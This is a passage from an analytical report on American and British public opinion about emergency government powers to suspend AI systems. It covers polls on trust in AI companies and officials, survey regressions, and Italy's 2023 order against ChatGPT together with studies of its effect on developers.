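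The effect could last longer if incidents keep happening. After a single break-in, worry might subside within a few months, as it did in the spring of 2020, but each new incident could renew it. Repeated escapes may also make officials look ineffective, so support for the power could grow while confidence in the people using it declines.

Opinions formed in a crisis are also easy to shift. Davis and Silver asked respondents about indefinitely detaining non-citizens suspected of terrorism, then challenged their answers. Among opponents, 43% moved towards the security position when the interviewer suggested that detention might prevent other crimes. Among supporters, 42% moved towards civil liberties when the interviewer suggested that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge. After an AI incident, the public would hear similar arguments from both sides within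 days, as officials warned of another attack and a company insisted its product was safe.

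## Trust in AI developers

The Quinnipiac University Poll reported on 30 September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. People who doubt that a company will stop its own system in time have good reason to want the government to be able to stop it. Surveys find that distrust of AI companies and support for emergency powers occur together, but both are also associated with fear of AI, which seems to matter more than distrust.

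### Why distrust might lead to support

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off faster than any government could. An emergency power is therefore useful mainly when the company won't act or acts too late.

Many Americans doubt AI companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have thought they were seeking both power and these advances. People can admire a company's research and still want a minister to be able to overrule it, simply because they suspect it would hesitate to switch off its best-selling product.

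Other kinds of distrust give people less direct reason to support emergency powers. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 76% said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. People who worry about secrecy have more reason to want compulsory reporting, since officials can't stop a system if nobody tells them it is dangerous. People who think companies can't control their own systems have more reason to want checks before release, because the company would usually have to carry out a shutdown order itself.

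### How many people trust AI companies

Estimates of the share of people who trust AI developers range from about one in ten to one in two. The lowest comes from *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for Demand Progress, which campaigns against a federal ban on state AI laws. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025. Only 12% trusted AI developers "to adequately prioritize safety", while 70% distrusted them and 19% were not sure. Trust was 8% among Democrats, 9% among independents and 18% among Republicans.

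The highest estimate comes from Fathom (2025), an American AI governance organisation, which found that 50% of respondents trusted tech companies to govern AI, compared with 35% for the federal government. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 21% put AI companies among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

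| Poll | What people judged | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Tech companies' governance of AI | 50% | Not given |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether developers prioritise safety | 12% | 70% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm | Not given | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% | 74% |
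| Navigator Research, October 2026 | AI companies as regulators (one of three choices) | 21% | Not asked |

Question wording probably explains much of the range. Demand Progress asked about safety, where people may already suspect companies of cutting corners. Fathom asked about governing AI, which may make people think of technical expertise, and "tech companies" could include firms whose phones and maps they use every day. Distrust varied less, at 70% to 74% in three of the polls.

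Another poll suggests that many people expect AI companies to do the opposite of what the public wants. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and about as many wanted the government to regulate AI like medicines, with extensive testing before release, instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development, yet around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards.

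Respondents to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey ranked the companies building advanced AI fourth among those who should decide how it develops, behind scientific organisations and government agencies. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and it described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to respondents before asking about them. People who had never thought about superhuman AI might well become more cautious after reading a definition of it.

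Distrust of AI companies predates the incidents of 2026. The consumer group Public Citizen lists an August 2023 poll in which 82% of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Distrust also varies by region. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust in the United States over the past year, according to Morning Consult, but net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) averages about +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia.

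Distrust of companies can also weaken support for a government power if people think the companies influence the government. In the Demand Progress poll, 78% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. TechRound reports that in the Ada Lovelace Institute's polling in Britain, 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. People who believe this might expect a minister to spare a favoured company or use the power against its rivals.

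### Trust and perceived risk in a 2023 survey

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of trust and support for restrictions. It uses an online survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023. The sample closely matched the census on age, gender, race, education, income and region. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so the results reflect early opinion.

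Respondents rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were about slowing AI down. One supported public campaigns to do this, one supported government regulation to do it, and one opposed such regulation, so the researchers scored it in reverse.

The other three statements supported bans on developing general AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on developing robots or AIs with feelings. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for the bans, a little above the neutral point of 4. All six statements are about AI development in general, so the policies they describe are closer to a pause than to an order against one system.

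Bullock and colleagues measured trust in companies by asking how far people trusted companies, whether they trusted the creators of models like GPT-4 to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its present and future versions. They measured trust in AI itself by averaging trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI, and perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements about human extinction and harm to oneself, people in the United States and future generations.

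The measure of trust in government is less straightforward, because two of its three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Those two raised the average to 4.2, but on the only question directly about trust, governments scored 3.1 and companies 3.4. The measure therefore mostly reflects whether people think governments are able to act, which may be the more relevant belief for an emergency power.

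The researchers then estimated how each kind of trust relates to support when the others stay the same. In simplified form, the full model is

support = b₁ × trust in companies + b₂ × trust in government + b₃ × trust in AI + b₄ × perceived risk + age, income and other characteristics

with every measure in standard deviations. A value of −0.27 for b₁ means that, among otherwise similar people, those one standard deviation higher in trust in companies were 0.27 standard deviations lower in support. The researchers ran the model once without perceived risk and once with it:

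| | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Controlling for perceived risk halves the association between distrust of companies and support for slowing AI down, and removes the association between distrust and support for bans. A one-standard-deviation difference in trust in companies is associated with a difference of about 0.2 points in support for slowing AI down on the original seven-point scale, compared with about 0.8 points for the same difference in perceived risk.

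The link between distrust and support may shrink for either of two reasons once perceived risk is taken into account. Distrust may make people see AI as dangerous and so raise support through fear, in which case the figures that leave out perceived risk are the better guide. Alternatively, fear of AI may make people distrust its developers, or a general unease may produce both, and then those figures exaggerate the effect of distrust. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly through its effect on perceived risk, but they acknowledge that their data can't test what causes what.

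Respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content may also make fear look more important than it is, because all seven statements used to measure perceived risk and support for bans are worded in the same direction. This tendency seems to have been mild, though. Support for regulation that slows AI down averaged 4.9, close to the 4.6 implied by average opposition of 3.4.

On the question that simply asked about trust, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). The relationship becomes positive only after controlling for trust in companies and in AI. The strongest supporters of government restrictions should therefore be people who trust the government but not the companies. That combination seems to be fairly uncommon, since people who trust one tend to trust the other (a correlation of 0.68).

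### Does distrust cause support?

CBS News concluded from its September 2026 poll that doubt that companies will manage AI responsibly on their own leads to "a wider call for government restrictions". This fits research cited by Bullock and colleagues, in which people who distrusted industry were more supportive of limits on fossil fuels. But the evidence on AI is mixed.

The largest newer test is Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey of December 2025. After controlling for perceived risk and other characteristics, they found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI needs regulation. People with high trust in the firms were about 0.13 points more supportive on the seven-point scale than people with low trust (95% range about −0.02 to +0.29), so distrust is unlikely to raise support by much.

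The same study does suggest that distrust affects who people want in charge. Respondents with high trust in technology firms slightly preferred that government, rather than the firms, write AI rules, and those with low trust preferred this more strongly. This result may be more relevant to emergency powers than the one on regulation in general, because such powers also let government make a decision that the company would otherwise make. It is tentative, however, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and asked about trust only after respondents had compared nine pairs of proposals.

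Differences between the American parties are evidence against a strong effect of trust in developers on support for regulation. In the Demand Progress poll, 58% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats distrusted AI developers, but the shares wanting compulsory safety standards before release were much closer, at 82% and 87%. Among Republicans, 18% trusted developers, but only 9% would have let them decide for themselves whether their models are safe. At least half of the Republicans who trusted developers were therefore unwilling to leave that decision to them.

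Trust in AI companies has also become more partisan. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). A month later, an AI Policy Institute poll still found only a 5-point gap between the parties in support for an off switch.

Many Republicans seem to make an exception for AI to their usual dislike of regulation. When Demand Progress asked whether people worried more about the government regulating business too much or too little, 61% of Republicans said too much and 25% said too little. When the question was about AI, 62% said too little and 24% said too much. Distrust of AI developers could explain this reversal, but so could fear of the technology.

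Young adults do not fit the theory well. Gallup found that they had become more sceptical of businesses' use of AI in 2026, yet voters under 35 were the least likely to want an off switch. Many people who like AI also want more rules for it. In Navigator Research's poll, 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who love the technology wanted more regulation.

Comparisons between countries also don't clearly show whether distrust drives support for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulating AI was lower in India, South Africa and Brazil than in Britain and the United States, which fits the idea that distrust drives support and is concentrated in the English-speaking world. But support was highest in China, and Morning Consult found high average trust in Asia, among other regions.

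Distrust of AI developers probably adds something to support for government powers, mostly among people who are already worried about AI. It may matter more for an emergency power than for regulation in general. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample that a company reported a dangerous fault in its model within a day, and the other half that journalists discovered the same fault a month later. If the second group were more willing to let a minister suspend the model, the company's conduct would explain the difference, not respondents' general unease. No published poll seems to have tried this.

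### When companies pause or ask for rules

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its model training for two weeks, and in late September it announced a wider halt. Major AI companies also publicly called for slower development and more oversight that September. These steps could have lowered demand for government powers by showing that companies can stop themselves, or raised it, because a company that calls for a slowdown is telling the public that its own technology is dangerous. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support in the 2023 survey.

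People may also doubt a company's reasons for wanting rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. Still, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system.

Demand for AI regulation rose over 2026, but the pauses don't seem to have sped up or slowed the trend much. Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI in early October, up six points from December 2025. The Decoder reports that the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% in the year to March 2026, before any of the pauses. The two questions differ, but the rates of increase are similar.

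Attention to AI changed faster. The share who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The companies' announcements may have contributed, but so may the aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of researchers who resigned.

There is little sign that the companies' calls reassured people. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed news of the calls, and 73% thought that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. At least 42% must therefore have done both, or about three in five of those who had followed the news. The poll ended before OpenAI announced its wider halt, and there is no earlier result for comparison, so it is impossible to say whether the 73% would have been higher without the calls.

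People also don't seem to see companies' restraint as a substitute for government rules. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Since 86% supported compulsory independent safety standards, at least 63% must have wanted both these standards and a halt or slowdown by companies. In 2025, Gallup had likewise found that majorities favoured government regulation and companies working together on shared rules.

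Verasight's question about blocking a risky system would be worth repeating, because Verasight published its results eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Separating the effects of the pauses and the incidents would require an experiment in which only some respondents read about a pause.

A voluntary pause could still reduce support for a particular government order. If a company has already withdrawn a dangerous model, a minister who then orders its withdrawal may look as though she only wants the credit. But OpenAI paused training, which does nothing about the risks of a model customers already use. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and people who distrust its motives may want the government to have a say in when it ends.

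## Trust in the authority that gives the order

People can support a government power without trusting the officials who would use it. In a Verasight poll published in July 2026, 80% of Americans supported letting the federal government block a risky AI system. In February, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). If the two samples are comparable, at least 47% of Americans hold both views.

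Distrust of the government can lead people to support or oppose emergency powers over AI, depending on what they fear officials will do. Someone who fears that officials will leave a dangerous system running, perhaps to please its maker, may want a stronger law that makes them act. Someone who fears that officials will ban a safe system to punish its owner has a reason to deny them the power. Most polls on AI do not distinguish between these fears.

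### Which bodies Americans trust with advanced AI

The most direct evidence on whom Americans trust comes from *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, an American research organisation. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025, weighted the sample to match the adult population, and presented the results at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

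Respondents first rated how important it was that "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 48% gave the top score and 78% gave at least 6. Because the question described the overseer as responsible, it did not measure whether people thought the government would be a responsible overseer.

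The next question asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was more popular than any of the six other answers. More than half of the respondents who gave a substantive answer chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership. The US government and private firms had moderate support, and few respondents chose a foreign government or no oversight at all.

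This ranking limits the possible shares. If the two partnerships together received more than half of the substantive answers, the more popular one received more than a quarter. "None of the above" was chosen more often than either, so it must have received at least about a fifth of all answers. By the same reasoning, fewer than two fifths of respondents chose the US government.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Their regression supports this to some extent, because people who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose a specific body, perhaps because they had thought more about the subject. But someone who has considered every option and trusts none of them might also choose "none of the above".

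The regression is a multinomial logit, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of choosing a particular body over "none of the above". In simplified form,

log(P(body) / P(none of the above)) = a + b₁ × importance of oversight + b₂ × importance of US leadership + b₃ × concern about Chinese leadership + age, income and sex

with a separate set of coefficients for each body. The coefficients below are for one extra point on each rating.

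| Body | Importance of oversight | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +0.208 | +0.162 | −0.046 (not significant) |
| Public-private partnership | +0.023 (not significant) | +0.250 | +0.044 (not significant) |
| US government | +0.111 | +0.231 | +0.135 |
| Private firms | −0.097 | +0.172 | +0.108 |

If two otherwise similar people rate oversight at 10 and 5, the first person's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" are e^(5 × 0.208), or about 2.8, times the second's. The ratio is 1.7 for the US government and 0.6 for private firms. People who rate oversight highest therefore lean towards an international body, while people worried about China lean towards the US government and American companies.

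The popularity of multinational partnerships is surprising, because the same respondents also valued US leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated its importance at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. The question about partnerships did not mention that the United States would have to share control, and polling in Fathom's *AI Governance* suggests that this omission matters. When Fathom mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) until its risks were better understood. Respondents were split almost evenly on international coordination to manage the slowdown, and support fell further when the question said that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. Americans who favor the idea of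 a multinational body might be much less happy if it ordered an American company to switch off its best model.

The RAND question also concerned running AI systems, not stopping them. Someone might expect the government to run a frontier model badly but still want it to be able to shut one down. A public-private partnership would be awkwardly placed to issue such an order, because it might include the company that the order targeted. However, CBS News also found a preference for sharing responsibility in September 2026, with Americans saying that companies and the government should manage AI together.

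Doubts about the government's role predate the current administration. GovAI (2019), a report by researchers then at Oxford, found that Americans trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage AI. But when the same survey asked who should build it, the US military came second with 49%, just behind university researchers with 50%, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Trust may therefore depend on which part of the state people have in mind, and they could react differently to an emergency order from a security agency than to one signed by a politician.

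### Approval of how governments handle AI

Most Americans disapprove of how the president has handled AI. In October 2026, AP-NORC put the share at 67%, the Los Angeles Times reports. A poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October found that two thirds disapproved and 30% approved, according to The Pulse of NH.

Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI has probably grown over the year, though by less than the difference in the raw figures. In January, 42% disapproved and 26% approved in YouGov's *Trump Issue Handling* (2026), but 31% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 62% disapproved in January and about 69% did in the October ABC poll. University of Massachusetts Amherst polls show a similar shift. Trump's net rating on AI, the share who thought he had handled it well minus the share who thought he had handled it poorly, fell from about −25 points in March to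 −34, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Favorite CNN Star Reveals His Latest Polling Disaster*.

These polls have limited bearing on emergency powers. The question in YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling* (2026), asked in September, is typical in naming the president but no particular decision. A respondent might disapprove because she thinks Trump has regulated too little or too much, or because she disapproves of nearly everything he does.

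In the United States, the more common complaint seems to be that the government neglects AI. In the October ABC poll, two thirds thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Many of them evidently do not blame Trump. About 68% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI, judging by the figures for "MAGA" supporters and other Republicans, so at least a fifth of Republicans must have both approved and wanted more regulation. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher who uses AI in her work, complained to the Associated Press that the government was going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". She would probably welcome an order against a dangerous system, even from a president she distrusts.

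Polls on presidential power in general show a fear of abuse. In autumn 2025, 64% of Americans thought Trump was "going too far" in expanding the powers of his office, according to Mint's *Majority see US 'off track,' give Trump poor marks on economy, immigration*. In the same poll, 59% disapproved of his performance as president, so at least a few people who approved of him also thought he was overreaching. Quinnipiac University's *Voters Give Democrats in Congress a Record Low Job Approval* (2025) also found that a majority thought he was going too far in his use of presidential power. This fear matters more when officials single out one company, as the suspicion of a political motive behind the order against Claude Fable 5 suggests.

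The British evidence points mostly to concern about neglect. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll, 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with technology companies first, and 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, so at least 73% held both views. For these people, distrust of ministers is probably part of the reason for wanting a regulator. The 84% is somewhat hard to interpret because a respondent can fear something without expecting it.

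British people also trust the state no more than business on AI. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 43% trusted companies that use AI-powered services and 41% trusted government agencies to manage AI-related data. Managing data differs from ordering a shutdown, but people who think officials would mishandle their records may also doubt that officials can judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

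### Does support depend on which party is in power?

If people judge a power by who holds it, each party's supporters should trust the government more when their party holds the presidency. Pew Research Center asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in February 2026, when Donald Trump was. The table shows the shares of respondents with little or no confidence in the government.

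| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, doubts about the government were 16 points more common among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 they were 13 points more common among Democrats, a swing of 29 points. Some of this swing probably reflects changing views of AI instead of the change of president, because the party gap in doubts about AI companies also moved 13 points in the same direction. Subtracting those 13 points leaves about 16 points specific to the government. This may subtract too much, since Democrats might distrust AI companies partly because they see them as close to Trump.

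Trust seems to have shifted quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office and before people had much time to judge his record on AI, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (The Next Web, 2026). Democrats were more confident in the European Union than in their own government, with 54% trusting it to regulate AI, compared with about a third of Republicans (Tech Brew, 2025). Different levels of worry about AI don't explain the partisan gap, since 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

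Support for the powers themselves has moved less than confidence has. The parties switched places on testing AI before use between the Maryland consultations of 2024 and 2025, but the swing was 15 points, about half the swing in confidence, and 81% of Democrats still supported the tests under Trump. Democrats were also slightly more likely than Republicans to want an off switch in June 2026, although the question did not specify who would control it. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security.

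Events can also move opinion more than partisanship does. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones. Biden was president during both surveys, so a change of president cannot explain the rise among Republicans. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a likelier explanation, though the surveys cannot confirm it. The difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant, so the larger rise among Republicans could be due to chance.

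Research on the Covid-19 pandemic also doesn't fit well with the idea that people accept emergency powers more readily when their own party is in office. Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to give up rights in 2020, while Trump was president. Governors made many of the lockdown decisions, which may have weakened the link to the president, but the parties also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. They disagree less about AI, so who gives the order could matter more.

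A government can gain little trust from party loyalty if its supporters distrust both parties. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said their own party would handle it better. In the October ABC poll, 49% trusted neither. The results don't show this distrust when a question leaves out that option. In April, for example, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would.

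Among Republicans, loyalty to Trump himself may matter more than loyalty to the party. In the ABC poll, 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. An emergency order that he signed personally might therefore divide his party and put off most Democrats.

A poll question about "the government" may overstate how secure support for a law is, because the law will outlast the president respondents have in mind. A Republican who supports the power in 2026 might object to its use under a Democratic president. A Democrat who wants the power but fears how Trump would use it might drop her objections after he leaves office.

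### Safeguards

Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from ordinary survey questions, which cannot show how much each safeguard adds to support. The 89% British support for an independent regulator, for instance, does not show how many people would accept a minister having the same power. Independence does address both fears, because ministers would find it harder to use the regulator against a political opponent and could not tell it to spare a favoured company. It may also keep support from falling when another party takes office.

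Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment comes closest to testing whether the choice of authority matters. In it, the purpose of the rules mattered far more than who wrote them. But the experiment described all government rule-makers only as "government authorities", and it did not vary court review, published reasons or an end date.

Court review has the best indirect support among the safeguards the experiment left out. In the Maryland consultation, 66% found the argument for going to a judge convincing, and most Americans opposed searches without a warrant even after the attacks of September 2001. People may feel less strongly about a company's servers than about someone's home. The timing of the review would also matter, because a hearing after the order takes effect avoids delay but may come too late to save a small company's business.

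Publishing the reasons for an order could raise or lower support for it, just as Davis and Silver's respondents changed their views on detention about equally often whichever side's argument they heard. A minister who explains what a model did and whom it could hurt might win over sceptics, but a weak explanation would be easy for the company to attack. Officials may also have to withhold details that would help others misuse the model, which makes the order look more suspicious.

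Emergency orders need an end date because people's willingness to accept them can fade within months, as it did during the pandemic. An open-ended suspension of an AI system could outlast public support for it. If the order lapsed after 30 days, officials would have to justify it again, though a company could wait for it to expire without fixing the fault.

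## What happened when governments used the power

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority limited ChatGPT's processing of personal data, and OpenAI complied by blocking access throughout Italy. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by cutting off both models for every customer worldwide. Neither agency had ordered the company to switch its service off.

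The authorities also differ in independence, which seems to matter for public trust. The Italian authority, the Garante, does not take instructions from ministers, whereas the Commerce Department answers to the president.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, a data leak affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Pasquale Stanzione, president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an emergency order against OpenAI. He used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority ban the processing of personal data or limit it temporarily or permanently. The Garante handled ChatGPT as a privacy problem because the EU AI Act did not exist yet.

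Bollettino ADAPT (2023), an Italian employment bulletin, lists three of the Garante's four complaints: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for using the data, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. A later decision, Garante Privacy (2024), describes the fourth, that OpenAI did not check users' ages. It offered the service to people over 13, but nothing stopped younger children from seeing answers unsuitable for them.

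Under the Garante's rules, the president can act alone if a matter is too urgent to wait for the other members of its panel. Such an order is void from the start unless the panel ratifies it at its first available meeting, within 30 days at most. The panel ratified the order on 8 April. The order therefore received a quick internal review, but it had no fixed end date.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report its steps to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder (2023) reported. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so OpenAI could hardly have kept serving Italians without breaking the order. But the block did little to address the complaint about training,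 because OpenAI had already used Italians' data to train a model that kept running outside Italy.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Data leak at ChatGPT |
| 30 March | The Garante's president signs the emergency order |
| 31 March | The Garante announces it |
| 1 April | The block on Italian users begins |
| 3 April | OpenAI emails the Garante to offer a meeting |
| 5 April | The Garante's panel and OpenAI's managers meet by video |
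| 6 and 7 April | OpenAI offers to cooperate and asks the Garante to lift the order |
| 8 April | The panel ratifies the order |
| 11 April | The Garante sets nine conditions |
| 28 April | ChatGPT returns |

### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

The nine conditions appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April before the Garante would suspend its order:

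1. publish a notice explaining how it uses people's data for training, including data about people who have never used ChatGPT;
2. give those people a way to object to this use;
3. give them a way to have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction is technically impossible;
4. show the notice to Italian users before they register or log back in;
5. stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
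6. give users a way to object to training on their data;
7. ask all Italian users their age when they first return, and keep out minors.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. By 15 May, OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante. By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for an age verification system that would start by 30 September. The system would exclude children under 13, and older minors without a parent's consent.

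These demands were fairly light. Only the third concerned ChatGPT's output, and none required OpenAI to retrain the model. The seventh relied on users to state their age honestly, so a 12-year-old could still get in by lying. The Garante's worry about children was only partly resolved when the service returned. It had nevertheless said in its press release, *ChatGPT*, that the urgency would end once OpenAI met the April conditions.

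OpenAI met the Garante's demands two days early. Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, reported the return for the Associated Press on 28 April. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, quotes the Garante as saying that the company had made more information available to users and non-users across Europe, and in some cases beyond it. Italy's regulator had therefore changed the service for people in countries whose own regulators had not restricted it.

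The Garante suspended its order without cancelling it, and kept the right to take urgent action again if OpenAI's measures proved inadequate. It continued its investigation, partly through a task force of European data protection authorities, and was still issuing decisions on the case in November 2024. The emergency order took a day to announce and about four weeks to resolve, while the ordinary procedure took more than a year and a half.

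### How Italians responded

A commentator in Bollettino ADAPT had the impression that most reactions were negative, as if the Garante were obstructing technological progress, and compared the mood to March 2020, when the pandemic began. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, cite Italian software developers who complained online about losing a tool they used every day and feared that Italian companies would fall behind.

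Razzante (2023) defended the order in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, calling it a timely halt and expecting it to set a precedent, since no other authority in the world had taken such a decision.

Carlo Blengino, a lawyer, objected to the procedure. In a message to a mailing list, which Benedetto (2023) quotes in a reply, he pointed out that the president had acted alone on grounds of exceptional urgency without saying what made the case urgent. Blengino thought this was a bad start that would invite criticism, some of it opportunistic. His objection seems fair. ChatGPT had been available for four months and the leak was ten days old, so the panel's four members could probably have met by video call before the decision. Their later approval shows that they agreed with the president, but it doesn't explain why he couldn't have consulted them first.

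### Developers' output and attempts to get around the ban

The ban let economists measure what people lose when a government cuts off an AI tool. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the largest but least reliable estimate, that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

That figure covers only software releases, which are finished versions of a program for others to download, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day about 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error was about 1 point, so the share could have fallen by anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths. These developers' other activity did not change significantly, and neither did the activity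 of developers who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper in 2024 with one covering more than 36,000 developers in Italy and other European countries. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output in the first four working days. But the share of developers who closed an issue (dealt with a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from about 1.4%, a drop of roughly a third.

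Less experienced developers seem to have done better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the two business days after the ban, though this effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT either gave beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix or distracted them, but their data can't show which.

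Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the whole four-week ban and found clearer harm. They compared Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones, 88,022 people in all, and estimated that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4% and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing projects rose by 9.6%.

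A 6.4% loss over roughly 20 working days is a little more than one day's work per developer. This average includes any developers who did not use ChatGPT, so regular users probably lost more.

The two papers' findings differ most on beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, so these developers should have lost the most during the ban. The papers cover different time spans, which may explain part of the difference. Beginners might have finished work already under way in the first few days and got stuck only when starting something new. Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding that beginners' early benefit from the ban soon faded is consistent with this explanation, but neither paper tests it.

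Some Italians tried to get around the block:

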